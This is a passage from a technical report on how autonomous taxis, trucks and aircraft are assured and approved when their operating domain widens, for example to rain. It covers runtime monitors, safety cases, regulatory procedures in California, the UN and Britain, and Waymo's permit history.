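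Changing the software and its operating conditions at the same time leaves the developer with no direct comparison. Suppose the old software brakes hard twice per 1,000 km in dry weather, and the new software does so five times per 1,000 km in a mixture of dry and wet weather. The increase could come from the rain, the retraining or both, so the developer cannot tell whether the new software has become worse on dry roads.

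The developer can avoid this confusion by releasing the new software in dry weather first, comparing it with the old version there, and adding rain later. This order works even when the old software can't drive in rain at all. It takes longer and may require two approvals, but if something goes wrong, the developer has fewer possible causes to investigate.

### Conditions that combine

Rain affects more than one quantity in the safety case. Suppose it reduces the braking rate from 3 to 2 m/s² and the detection range from 40 to 30 m. Engineers get a speed limit of 42 km/h if they test the brakes on a wet track with a clear view, and 43 km/h if they test detection in simulated rain and assume the dry braking rate. Even the lower limit is too high for rain, because each test includes only one of the two reductions.

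But with both effects together, the taxi must satisfy

0.5v + v²/4 ≤ 30,

which gives v = 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. At 42 km/h, it would hit an obstacle first detected 30 m away at about 23 km/h. Each test was correct, but neither covered the situation that the taxi will face in real rain.

Ten conditions with two values each, such as wet or dry and busy or quiet, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An eleventh condition adds another 1,024, none of which the developer has tested. A safety case with separate evidence for each of the eleven conditions could therefore look complete while covering very few combinations.

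Engineers can reduce the work by testing every pair of values instead of every combination. Six well-chosen combinations can cover every pair for ten such conditions, and seven are enough for eleven. These tests can find faults that occur whenever two conditions coincide, but they may miss a fault that requires three. Passing them is also weak evidence that there are no intermittent faults, because some pairs may occur in just one test.

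Ordinary driving won't reliably fill these gaps before approval. Suppose rain, low sun and roadworks each affect a tenth of trips, independently. All three then coincide on one trip in 1,000, so a programme of 500 test trips has a 61% chance of never encountering them together. Twenty taxis each making 20 trips a day would encounter all three together about every two and a half days.

Engineers therefore need to use what they know about the machine to choose which combinations of conditions to test. Rain and low sun are worth testing together because both affect the camera, while rain and the colour of the taxi probably aren't. This selection is a claim in the safety case, and it needs a reason that an assessor can check.

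### Damage from retraining

A developer will often retrain the perception network on rainy images before adding rain. This can make detection worse on dry streets.

More training doesn't guarantee improvement, even when the task stays the same. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested a simulated driving network at five stages of its training. In ordinary traffic, it crashed 0.50 times per kilometre at the second stage, 0.66 at the third and 0.29 at the fifth. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to repair a learned system may make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

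An average can also hide new errors. Suppose the old network misses 20 of 10,000 pedestrians in the dry recordings and the new one misses 15, but nine of those 15 are pedestrians the old one detected. If most of the nine are children near a school, the taxis could be more dangerous on a street where they were already allowed to drive. The developer should compare the two networks case by case and investigate each new error.

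Retraining can also invalidate a domain monitor that nobody has changed. If the monitor relies on the network's internal values, which retraining changes, its alarm threshold no longer has the error rate that engineers measured. If they recalibrate the monitor with rainy images included, it will classify more rain as familiar. It may not raise an alarm in a downpour that looks similar to the new training data but is too heavy for the taxi to drive in safely.

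### Whether a new controller requires a new monitor assessment

Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers don't have to reverify a runtime safeguard when they change the primary controller. Bishop and colleagues argue that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it protects. Both positions are very important to a developer who retrains often.

An invented case shows the difficulty. Suppose the primary controller creates a hazard once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor misses one hazard in 1,000. The accident rate is

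1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million hours.

The developer then installs a new controller that creates hazards just as rarely as the old one, but they are of a different kind, and the monitor misses one in ten of them. The accident rate rises a hundredfold, to one per million hours, although the monitor is the same. If the new controller created hazards ten times less often than the old one, the accident rate would still be one per 10 million hours, ten times the original rate. In that case, a developer who reused the old miss rate would expect only one accident per billion hours.

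Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the experiment with the five training stages. The primary controller was a neural network, and the monitor used conventional software and a separate lidar sensor to detect obstacles and brake. They simulated 2,400 trips, using four sets of random events for each combination of 150 routes and four traffic levels. They first ran each controller without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, then replayed the trips with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before a crash. The table shows the results with twice the usual number of vehicles.

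| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, the stage 5 controller crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 controller, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. It had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor handled well, so a larger share of its remaining errors were ones the monitor could not correct. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the stage 5 controller with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. A developer who assumed the monitor still worked as well as it had at stage 2 would have predicted 0.107.

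These cars crashed every few kilometres, which no developer would accept on a road, and the monitor could not cause crashes by braking needlessly. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. A safety case therefore cannot simply assume that the monitor works equally well with every controller.

Hobbs and colleagues are right about a safeguard with a proof of forward invariance, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The safeguard then catches every hazard the proof covers, so it doesn't matter which of them the controller creates.

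Bishop and colleagues are right about a safeguard that misses some hazards, because of imperfect sensors for example. The accident rate is then

h₁m₁ + h₂m₂ + …,

where h is how often the controller creates each type of hazard and m is the probability that the monitor misses that type. Changing the controller changes the values of h. Engineers could reuse the values of m if they had divided hazards finely enough for each value to stay constant, but that is hard to establish for something as varied as city traffic.

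Most vehicles need both kinds of claim. Engineers can prove that the taxi will stop if it detects an obstacle at 40 m and can brake at 3 m/s². This conditional claim still holds with a new controller, but the claim that the taxi detects obstacles often enough does not carry over, because the new controller may drive close to different obstacles or approach them from different angles. A developer should therefore keep the two claims separate in the safety case. Adding rain requires rechecking both, because it changes the braking rate as well as detection.

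Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. This retesting removes much of the saving that made runtime assurance attractive, except where the proof's assumptions hold without relying on imperfect perception.

### Revising only the affected parts

A modular safety case divides the argument into parts, each listing what it guarantees and what it assumes. The taxi's brake module might guarantee a stop within 40 m from 50 km/h, assuming a braking rate of at least 3 m/s². When that assumption changes, engineers follow the links to every claim that relied on it. This procedure, called change-impact analysis, can save a lot of work by leaving unrelated modules alone.

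Applied to the taxi, it would quickly find the claims about braking and detection, because the braking rate and a clear view are listed among their assumptions. It would also find the domain monitor if somebody had written down that any rain counts as an exit. But it would miss the danger from drivers behind if the engineers had never recorded their assumption that those drivers could stop.

Change-impact analysis follows links in the old safety case, so it also can't find a hazard missing from that case, such as aquaplaning. The developer therefore has to do a new hazard analysis for rain, starting from what can happen on a wet street, and then compare the results with the old hazard list.

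Modules save less work when the developer retrains a large network. A change to the brake software may affect two or three claims, while a change to the perception network can affect obstacle detection, lane detection, the domain monitor and every manoeuvre that uses them. A developer can limit the effect by using separate networks for separate tasks, but the networks may still share a camera and training data.

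### Safety cases that change during operation

Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015. A conventional safety case describes the system as it was when the developer finished the document. A dynamic safety case adds measurements from operation so that engineers or software can revise the argument when an assumption stops being true.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, includes safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer must investigate whether the claim still holds. Loba and colleagues (2025) note that UL 4600 provides criteria for judging a safety case but doesn't prescribe how to construct its argument.

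Their 2026 paper works through an example with automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. The approved domain includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. The top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves this domain. To support it, the developer must show that the truck measures road type and snowfall correctly, recognises when they are outside the permitted limits, and then manoeuvres into a minimal risk condition.

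The general template behind the example left out the final step. A truck could have recognised heavy snow, driven on, and still satisfied every claim in the template. Loba and colleagues added the missing claim for the trucks and also recommend correcting the template, since other developers may use it.

Two indicators in the example are how often the truck fails to recognise heavy snowfall and how often the manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition. If too many manoeuvres fail, the developer can improve the manoeuvre. If the truck misses heavy snowfall too often, the developer can change its sensors, restrict its domain or adjust the threshold. Adjusting the threshold is sometimes reasonable, because early thresholds are partly guesses, but a developer under commercial pressure could keep raising it until the warning disappears. Deriving the threshold from the permitted accident risk before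 service begins would make this harder.

An indicator also needs enough events. Suppose the threshold for missed snowfall is 1% and the true rate is 5%. In a month with five snowfalls, the truck has a 77% chance of recognising all of them. Even with 60 snowfalls, that chance is 5%. The truck's own log can't reveal the misses, because a truck that fails to recognise snow records a clear road. The developer needs an independent source, such as weather stations.

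The truck example is a worked illustration and uses no data from operating trucks. Trials of dynamic safety cases are rare in other fields too. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to robots that work alongside people and reports that practical applications remain scarce.

Indicators become useful only after the vehicle has started operating in the new conditions, so they can't provide the evidence for approving operation in rain. They can show that the approval was a mistake, perhaps early enough to withdraw it before anyone is hurt.

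### Estimating the risk in current conditions

A crossed threshold shows which claim may be false, but not how much the risk has increased. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for estimating the increase while the system runs.

It starts from a bow-tie diagram, which connects threats to a dangerous event in the middle and then to its consequences, with barriers between them that can stop the sequence. In the example, the threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle in the car's path. The first barrier is the neural network, which should slow the car. If it doesn't, the car approaches the obstacle too fast, and a radar-based emergency brake is the last barrier before a collision.

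For a single threat, the estimated collision rate is

threat rate × (1 − b₁) × (1 − b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the probabilities that the network and the emergency brake succeed in the current conditions. Hartsell and colleagues estimated these probabilities from simulations. The emergency brake succeeded about 83% of the time in little or no rain, about 70% in moderate rain and only about 5% in heavy rain, because rain added noise to the radar.

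If a threat appears once a minute and the network handles 90% of threats, the collision rate is about 0.017 per minute with little rain and 0.095 in heavy rain. If heavy rain also reduces the network's success rate to 60%, the collision rate rises to 0.38 per minute, more than 20 times the rate with little rain. When the estimated rate exceeds a set limit, the corresponding claim in the safety case becomes invalid and the car can stop.

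Hartsell and colleagues tested the estimates in 608 simulated runs with different weather and camera faults. Their changing estimates fitted the observed collisions much better than a constant rate did, even though the researchers had set the constant rate to the true average, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. The estimates were fairly accurate up to one collision per minute and too high above that. The researchers also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle but had not yet validated the estimates for that vehicle across many runs.

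This is more evidence than a worked illustration provides, but the simulated car had 0.83 collisions per minute, which made failures easy to count. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that failures in a mature system often come from rare combinations of conditions, which random simulations would seldom produce.

The method is also weak on combinations. To reduce the amount of data needed, it estimates the effect of each condition separately and then combines the estimates. For two independent conditions, the formula is

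P(success | rain, night) = P(success | rain) × P(success | night) / P(success).

Suppose a barrier succeeds 90% of the time overall, 85% in rain and 85% at night. The formula gives about 80% for rainy nights. But if a fifth of driving is in rain and a fifth is at night, the barrier could have the same averages and still succeed only 65% of the time on rainy nights. It would then fail 35% of the time on those nights instead of the predicted 20%.

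New conditions cause a further problem. For conditions with separate categories, the method estimates a barrier's success as

1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2),

where n is the number of simulated runs in that condition and k is the number of failures. For a condition with no runs at all, this gives 50%. That number comes entirely from the formula, and a developer should not mistake it for evidence. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how the vehicle looks up these probabilities in stored tables during operation. Before adding a new condition to the domain, engineers would have to fill in the tables for it and check them against real driving.

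The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs increased the time per cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.7 m in that extra time. If braking had to wait for the monitors, the stopping distance in the safety case would have to include those 2.7 m.

### Looking for reasons to reject the argument

Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, asks engineers to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence appears to support it. Engineers must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues explain in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) that the aim is to reach a point where no credible new information would change the conclusion.

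Suppose the taxi developer claims that the network detects pedestrians in rain, citing 500 successful track tests. A reviewer might object that the sprinklers produced larger drops than real rain, that the dummies wore dry clothes, or that a technician cleaned the camera before every run. The developer could answer the last objection by repeating the tests after an hour of driving on wet roads. If the developer can't reproduce real drops on the track, the safety case has to include that doubt, and perhaps a lower speed limit to allow for it.

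Looking for defeaters suits claims that only appear to survive a widening step, because a reviewer can ask about assumptions that engineers didn't write down. A change-impact analysis follows only the written ones. For the claim that the taxi can pull over safely, for example, a reviewer could ask what happens to the car behind it.

The search still depends on what the reviewers can imagine, and the developer's staff may not look hard for reasons to delay a launch. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0, along with measuring confidence and handling remaining doubts. They add that engineers still build and update these cases largely by hand, which is slow when the software changes often.

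To remedy this, they propose a more systematic checklist. It divides development into requirements, testing and operation after release, and considers six factors within these phases: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. They apply it to a self-driving vehicle with end-to-end AI, in which a learned system handles the whole task from sensor data to driving. For the taxi, the entry on measurement might prompt someone to ask whether the rain sensor can tell moderate rain from a downpour. A good test would be to plant known gaps in a safety case and compare how many of them reviewers find with and without the checklist.

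## How authorities approve a wider domain

A developer that has revised its safety case for rain still needs permission to drive in it, and authorities differ in how much they ask the developer to prove again. Some require a fresh assessment for each new condition, while others approve a method for making changes and then let the developer apply it. Many of the rules for learned software are new or unfinished.

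### Coverage at every operating point

The aviation standard closest to the Simplex design is ASTM F3269, which ASTM International first published in 2017, with a second edition in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explained the reasoning behind the second edition in *ASTM F3269*, written while that edition was still in ballot.

The standard calls the primary controller the complex function and the backup controller the recovery function. It also includes an input manager, which checks data before the monitor, switch or backup uses them. These protective parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. For example, if an autopilot error could destroy the aircraft, the developer must build the monitor, switch and backup to the strictest level, but not the autopilot.

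The developer then describes all the conditions in which the complex function is meant to work, using quantities such as speed and sensor range. Every operating point within those conditions needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must add it or exclude the point.

The developer therefore has to show coverage of every new point in a wider domain. Suppose a delivery drone flies over farmland, and its backup lands it straight down. The developer wants it to cross a river 300 m wide. The monitor may work just as well over water, but landing in the river isn't safe. A new backup could fly to the nearer bank, up to 150 m away, or 15 seconds at 10 m/s. The developer would have to forbid crossings whenever the battery might not last that long.

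The rule is easy to apply when a few measurable quantities describe the domain, but much harder for a city street, where nobody can list every operating point. The standard also leaves the design of the monitor to the developer, who has to agree with the authority on how much of the aircraft the argument covers.

### A safety filter and a military checklist

MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's list of airworthiness criteria, assumes that engineers can verify a controller directly. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines how a neural network behind a barrier filter could comply with the handbook's sections on system safety and computer systems.

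Rowanhill and colleagues found two criteria that a developer could not practically meet by verifying the network. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards, and criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the functions of the integrated system. For both, they propose that the developer instead argue that every command passes through the filter, that the filter releases only commands that satisfy the safety constraints, and that engineers have derived its barrier functions correctly. The argument must also show that the filter can satisfy all the constraints at once, because these can conflict. For example, one constraint might require an aircraft to climb away from a hill while another keeps it below a height limit.

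The argument only partly meets 14.3.3, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. For example, a filter that keeps an aircraft above a minimum height provides no evidence about whether the controller wastes fuel.

The evidence includes an authority-approved specification of each constraint, checked models of the vehicle, limits on outside disturbances and an analysis of extreme cases. If the developer later wants to fly in stronger winds, the approval of a minimum height can stand, but the developer must revise the disturbance limits and recheck every derivation and extreme case that used them. Rowanhill and colleagues worked with an abstract design, so their study shows what an applicant could submit, but an authority might still reject such evidence for a real aircraft.

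### When the pilot is the backup

Skoog and Hook (2019), in *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches*, propose runtime assurance as a cheaper way to certify autopilots for small aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the report with a disclaimer that it is not FAA policy. Skoog and Hook estimate that a traveller in a small private aircraft is more than 11 times as likely to die per mile as one in a car. Autopilots could prevent many accidents in which pilots lose control, but installing even a simple one on a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, which is more than some older aircraft are worth.

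Their design combines a less strictly certified autopilot with a certified monitor, and the human pilot is the backup. In early tests, researchers gave a small drone's autopilot deliberately unreliable position data. When the monitor detected an implausible jump in position, it handed control to a pilot on the ground.

The monitor did this several times in each flight, and it was sometimes unclear who was flying. Pilots testing Auto GCAS similarly believed they had flown a recovery that the system had started just before they did. The researchers tried delaying the alert to the drone's pilot and concluded that it should be prompt and forceful. They also needed detailed recordings of the monitor's behaviour to understand what had happened.

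Skoog and Hook calculated how the pilot's reaction time affects when the monitor must act. In their simplified model, the aircraft must not bank beyond 90 degrees. If it is banked at φ degrees and rolling further at p degrees per second, and the pilot applies full opposite control after t seconds, the largest bank angle it reaches is

φ + p/2 − 22.5 ln(1 + pe^(−2t)/45).

At a roll rate of 40 degrees per second, the monitor could wait until the bank angle reached 84 degrees if the pilot reacted instantly. It must act at 76 degrees if the pilot takes half a second to react, and at 73 if the pilot takes one second. Any approval therefore depends on an assumed reaction time. To allow the autopilot in conditions where pilots react more slowly, the developer has to make the monitor act earlier, even though the autopilot and the aircraft are the same.

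The same reasoning applies to other safety equipment. An FAA-sponsored report examines how to fit automatic ground-collision avoidance to small aircraft. These aircraft would also need a way for the system to control them.

### Frozen models and models that learn in service

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance recommends an incremental approach. It treats "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, as a separate problem from "learning" AI, which keeps changing during operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, but not models that learn in service. Khan's quadrotor, which updated its own safe set during flight, would fall outside that guidance.

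Retraining a frozen model changes an approved design. Aviation rules class a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as reliability and operation, and as major otherwise. A major change needs new approval. A developer would struggle to justify classing the retraining of a collision-avoidance network as minor, because retraining can introduce new errors even when average performance improves. A model that learns in service may have no stable version to classify.

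SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025, and its first edition focuses on models trained offline. Even after publication, an authority must accept the standard as a way of meeting its rules before applicants can rely on it. Until then, applicants have to agree on a method with the authority for each project.

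### California's two approvals

A company needs approval from two state agencies to run a paid driverless taxi service in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers.

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some took effect immediately, and the department is phasing in the rest. A developer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies for a commercial permit. For cars, each testing phase requires 50,000 miles.

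To widen the approved domain, the developer submits an amended application and waits for approval. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists the changes that require an amendment. The table applies that list to an imaginary taxi service whose permit covers one city's streets, in daylight and dry conditions, at up to 35 mph.

| Proposed change | Amended application required? |
|---|---|
| Drive in rain | Yes, if the permit lists rain as a restricted condition |
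| Use motorways | Yes |
| Open in a second city | Yes |
| Operate at night | Yes |
| Add a different vehicle model | Yes |
| Raise the maximum speed to 55 mph | Yes |
| Raise the maximum speed to 50 mph | No, because the increase is not more than 15 mph |
| Retrain the perception network | Not listed |
| Grow from 100 cars to 8,000 | Not listed |

The speed rule requires no amended application for an increase from 35 to 50 mph, but the developer's safety case would have to change a good deal. With the reaction time and 3 m/s² braking rate of the earlier example, stopping takes about 49 m from 35 mph and about 94 m from 50 mph.

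The lack of a limit on fleet size may matter more, because a rare fault causes crashes more often in a larger fleet. Companies don't need the DMV's approval to add cars, though the DMV can follow fleet growth through the mileage and collision data they report.

An amended application for cars requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain. Heavy trucks need 250,000 miles, of which up to 200,000 may come from outside California. The developer must also certify that the vehicle can't drive itself outside its approved domain, and explain how the vehicle recognises weather that requires it to seek a minimal risk condition.

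The mileage provides little evidence about rare accidents. By the calculation used for the 275 million miles, 25,000 miles without a given type of event shows with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about once in 8,300 miles. The rule also sets no minimum mileage for each condition, so if rain made up 5% of the test, the developer would have 1,250 miles of evidence about it. The test miles can reveal common problems, but the rest of the case must rely on other evidence.

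A company may complete the 25,000 miles with a safety driver even if the expanded service will run without one. The driver might prevent failures that would otherwise appear in the record. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department stopped requiring reports of every disengagement because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report hard braking and takeovers caused by system failures. This change keeps needless takeovers out of the data but could also leave out useful precautionary ones.

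The department asks for a comprehensive description of the safety case instead of all the supporting evidence, which can be long and highly technical. It can request more information and consult outside experts. A summary is quicker to review, but a reviewer who reads only the summary may miss an assumption in the evidence, such as one about how drivers behind the taxi will react.

The department has 30 business days to identify missing material and, once the application is complete, another 30 to request corrections. If it requests corrections, the application expires unless it is approved within a year of submission. Approved permits don't expire, so a company that never applies to widen its domain doesn't have to renew its whole case regularly.

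The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025) describes how the commission and the DMV divide the work. The commission relies on the DMV to judge the driving. After the DMV approves a wider domain, the company sends the commission an updated passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how passengers identify the right car, call for help and get out safely.

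Anyone can protest within 20 days, and commission staff can approve an uncontested plan themselves. They approved that 2025 request 54 days after the taxi company Waymo filed it. The next request, for a larger area and a new vehicle, took 198 days, according to the approval letter from the California Public Utilities Commission (2026).

*California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (Covington, 2026) notes that the DMV's new rules leave the California Public Utilities Commission's requirements unchanged. Those requirements may still change, because the commission is reviewing its policies separately. It issued a proposed decision on 4 September (*Track 1A Decision*, 2026).

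### United Nations and British rules

The UN regulation on automated driving systems, which the forum adopted in June 2026, had not taken effect by October because countries have six months to object to a new UN vehicle regulation before it can enter into force. Under the usual UN procedure, a manufacturer must notify the approval authority of modifications to an approved vehicle type. The authority can then extend the existing approval, with or without new tests, or require a new approval. The manufacturer's safety case covers a stated domain, so if rain is added to that domain, the parts of the case that assumed dry roads should be reviewed again.

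A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates. A manufacturer must have an audited process for managing updates and must track which software versions belong to each approved system. Before releasing an update, it must check whether the update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, go back to the authority.

This procedure works well for an update that explicitly adds rain to the domain. It is less reliable for a retrained network that keeps the same domain, because the manufacturer is the first to judge whether the update matters. A manufacturer that tested only the retrained controller could miss the kind of harm to the combined system that Terrosi and colleagues found.

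Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 links each authorisation to the places and circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself, so a company that wants to add new ones needs a change to its authorisation. The Act's aim is for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027 and to set out much of the detail in further regulations, so it is too early to know how much evidence a change to an authorisation will require.

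The Act also creates permits for passenger services. The local licensing authority must consent to permits for services that resemble taxis. As in California, permission to carry passengers is decided separately from whether the vehicle can drive safely, but the British Act gives local authorities a clearer opportunity to refuse.

### Approving changes in advance

In all these procedures, the authority considers a change after the developer proposes it. A predetermined change control plan instead lets the authority approve certain future changes when it approves the original product. US law has allowed such plans for medical devices since 2022. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final guidance on plans for AI-based devices in December 2024.

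The plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes and their limits; a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update; and an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might interact. A manufacturer that follows an approved plan can release the changes it covers without a new application, provided the device stays within its intended use.

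The EU AI Act contains a similar provision. A high-risk AI system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn in service, changes that its provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act therefore allows a kind of learning that EASA's guidance leaves out. However, it mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws, so a taxi developer couldn't rely on this provision directly.

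A plan could work well for a bounded update. Suppose it lets the taxi developer retrain the pedestrian detector for the same sensors and streets, provided each new version misses at most 5% more pedestrians in a fixed test than the version it replaces. After ten updates that each just passed, the detector would miss about 63% more pedestrians than the original. The plan should therefore compare every update with the version the authority first approved.

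The plan also has to limit repeated attempts. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developer tests 20 of them independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

It is harder to say whether a plan could add rain to the domain. The authority could approve the stopping formula from the braking example instead of a fixed speed limit. The plan would specify how to measure the braking rate and detection range together in real rain. The developer could then set the speed limit from the results without another decision from the authority.

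But the formula covers only stopping for an obstacle ahead, not aquaplaning or a driver behind who can't stop. To include those hazards in the plan, the developer would have to analyse rain, and the authority would have to review the analysis, before the first approval. Only the measurements would be left for later. A plan can therefore cover a new condition when both sides already understand its hazards and can state in advance which test results would be good enough.

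That is possible for a modest increase in speed on familiar streets, but hardly for a second city, where part of the work is finding out how it differs from the first. Similarly, the FDA's guidance allows limited changes to a device's use, such as better support for a particular group of patients once more data are available, but requires a new application for a new intended use.

### The case for approval at every step

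San Francisco has argued for stricter control of each expansion. In an application for rehearing published by its transport agency, SFMTA, the city objected to the commission's 2023 approval of Waymo's paid service. The approval did not limit the service's area, hours or fleet size within the city, or require reports on how often the cars interfered with traffic. The city also argued that the informal procedure had not produced enough evidence for the decision.

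Approval at every step brings in a reviewer who doesn't profit from the expansion. It also lets the authority refuse a new service before anyone depends on it, which is easier than cancelling rides that thousands of people already use. These advantages depend on the reviewer having enough evidence and expertise to find a mistake. A review that only confirms that the paperwork is complete adds delay without much protection.

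Approving a large expansion all at once also weakens this control. Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026) reports that Waymo promised a gradual rollout after its latest approval. The authority approved the whole area in one decision, and Waymo will choose how quickly to expand within it.

The DMV proposed that developers of heavy trucks list every route and local road they would use, but dropped the requirement after manufacturers objected that such lists would be hard to maintain as their services grew. The department relies instead on the safety case, regular data reports and its power to ask questions after an incident.

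Skoog and Hook argue that strict certification of devices for small aircraft can make each device more reliable but flying more dangerous overall, if useful safety equipment becomes too expensive for older aircraft.

A review can also delay a repair. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a month and has one crash per million miles. If an update would halve the crash rate, holding it back for a six-month review would allow six crashes that it would have prevented. An update that doubles the rate would cause 12 extra crashes if the developer released it without review and nobody noticed for six months. If the review catches every bad update, it prevents more crashes than it causes only when more than a third of updates are bad. With good monitoring, the developer would notice a bad update much sooner, which strengthens the case for releasing repairs quickly and being ready to withdraw them.

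This argument is strongest for repairs within the existing domain. California's list of changes doesn't include routine software updates, and developers must certify that they will make updates needed for safety. So the complaint that approval delays repairs is weaker there than in aviation, where a major design change needs approval even if it is meant to make the aircraft safer. Delaying a move into rain makes passengers wait longer for the service, but it doesn't make the cars already on dry roads less safe.

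### Powers to narrow or suspend a domain

An authority can accept more uncertainty about a step if it can reverse the step quickly. Under the 2026 rules, the California DMV can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, exclude certain roads or weather, or require a test driver in the car. It can do so immediately when it finds an imminent hazard. Companies don't need approval to grow their fleets. The power to reduce a fleet partly makes up for this, but the department can use it only after a problem becomes visible.

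The department normally gives 30 days' notice before it suspends a permit. It can suspend one immediately if, for example, the company misrepresented safety information or deployed functions it had not disclosed. If the driving system is under an open federal recall, an immediate suspension applies only to the affected vehicles. The company can request a hearing, but an immediate suspension or restriction remains in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must show how it has corrected the problem.

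Local emergency officials can also narrow the domain temporarily. When they mark an area as closed, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

The California Public Utilities Commission can also reverse its decisions. Its *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* lists a 2023 approval for the taxi company Cruise as "currently stayed", or on hold. The British Act lets the government vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The FAA can impose new operating limits on every aircraft of a type through an airworthiness directive.

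Narrowing a domain doesn't automatically restore the earlier level of safety. Suppose a developer retrains its taxis' driving network for rain, and the authority later withdraws permission to drive in rain. The taxis are again limited to dry weather, but they now use the retrained network, and most of their dry-weather record came from the old one. Before approving the expansion, the authority should ask whether the developer can also restore the old software, and whether that version still works with the current maps and sensors.

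## What staged widening has looked like in practice

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. California's records show how its approved domain grew, but not when Waymo began to use each permission. It waited almost two years to use its permission for freeways.

### Three amendments in California

When Waymo applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides, its approved domain covered San Francisco and parts of neighbouring San Mateo County. The California DMV has since enlarged that domain three times. After each approval, Waymo sent the California Public Utilities Commission an updated passenger safety plan. The commission gives the dates in its approval letter of August 2026.

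| DMV approval | Area added | Roads and speed limits | Weather | Vehicle | Passenger plan filed, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | Freeways, streets and rural roads, up to 65 mph | Rain and fog, but no snow or ice accumulation | Jaguar I-PACE | 19 January, 1 March 2024 |
| 17 March 2025 | More of the Peninsula and South Bay, including San José | All road types and speed limits | All rain and fog, but no widespread snow or ice | Jaguar I-PACE | 26 March, 19 May 2025 |
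| 21 November 2025 | Large parts of northern and southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego | Unchanged | Unchanged | Adds the Ojai | 28 January, 14 August 2026 |

The first amendment widened the permitted weather as well as the area, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0002* (2024). It still excluded off-road driving and one-way mountain roads.

Waymo presented the second amendment as an expansion of territory, but the domain statement attached to its *Advice Letter 0003* (2025) also replaced the 65 mph limit with "all speed limits" and "rain" with "all rain", and dropped the mountain roads from its exclusions. None of these changes appears in the letter's list of key updates. Since no amount of rain now takes the car outside its domain, safety in a downpour depends on the car driving more slowly, which Waymo says it tends to do.

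The third amendment did not change the road and weather terms, but it added a new vehicle, the Ojai, along with the new areas. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) shows that the permit also allows the Ojai in San Francisco, so Waymo can separate the effects of the two changes by running it there as well.

Waymo may restrict its cars further at any time, for example on certain roads or in certain weather. It says that it validates its system in each new area before driving there without a person at the wheel. It calls the technology "highly transferable to new environments", but the permit records contain no results that would test this claim.

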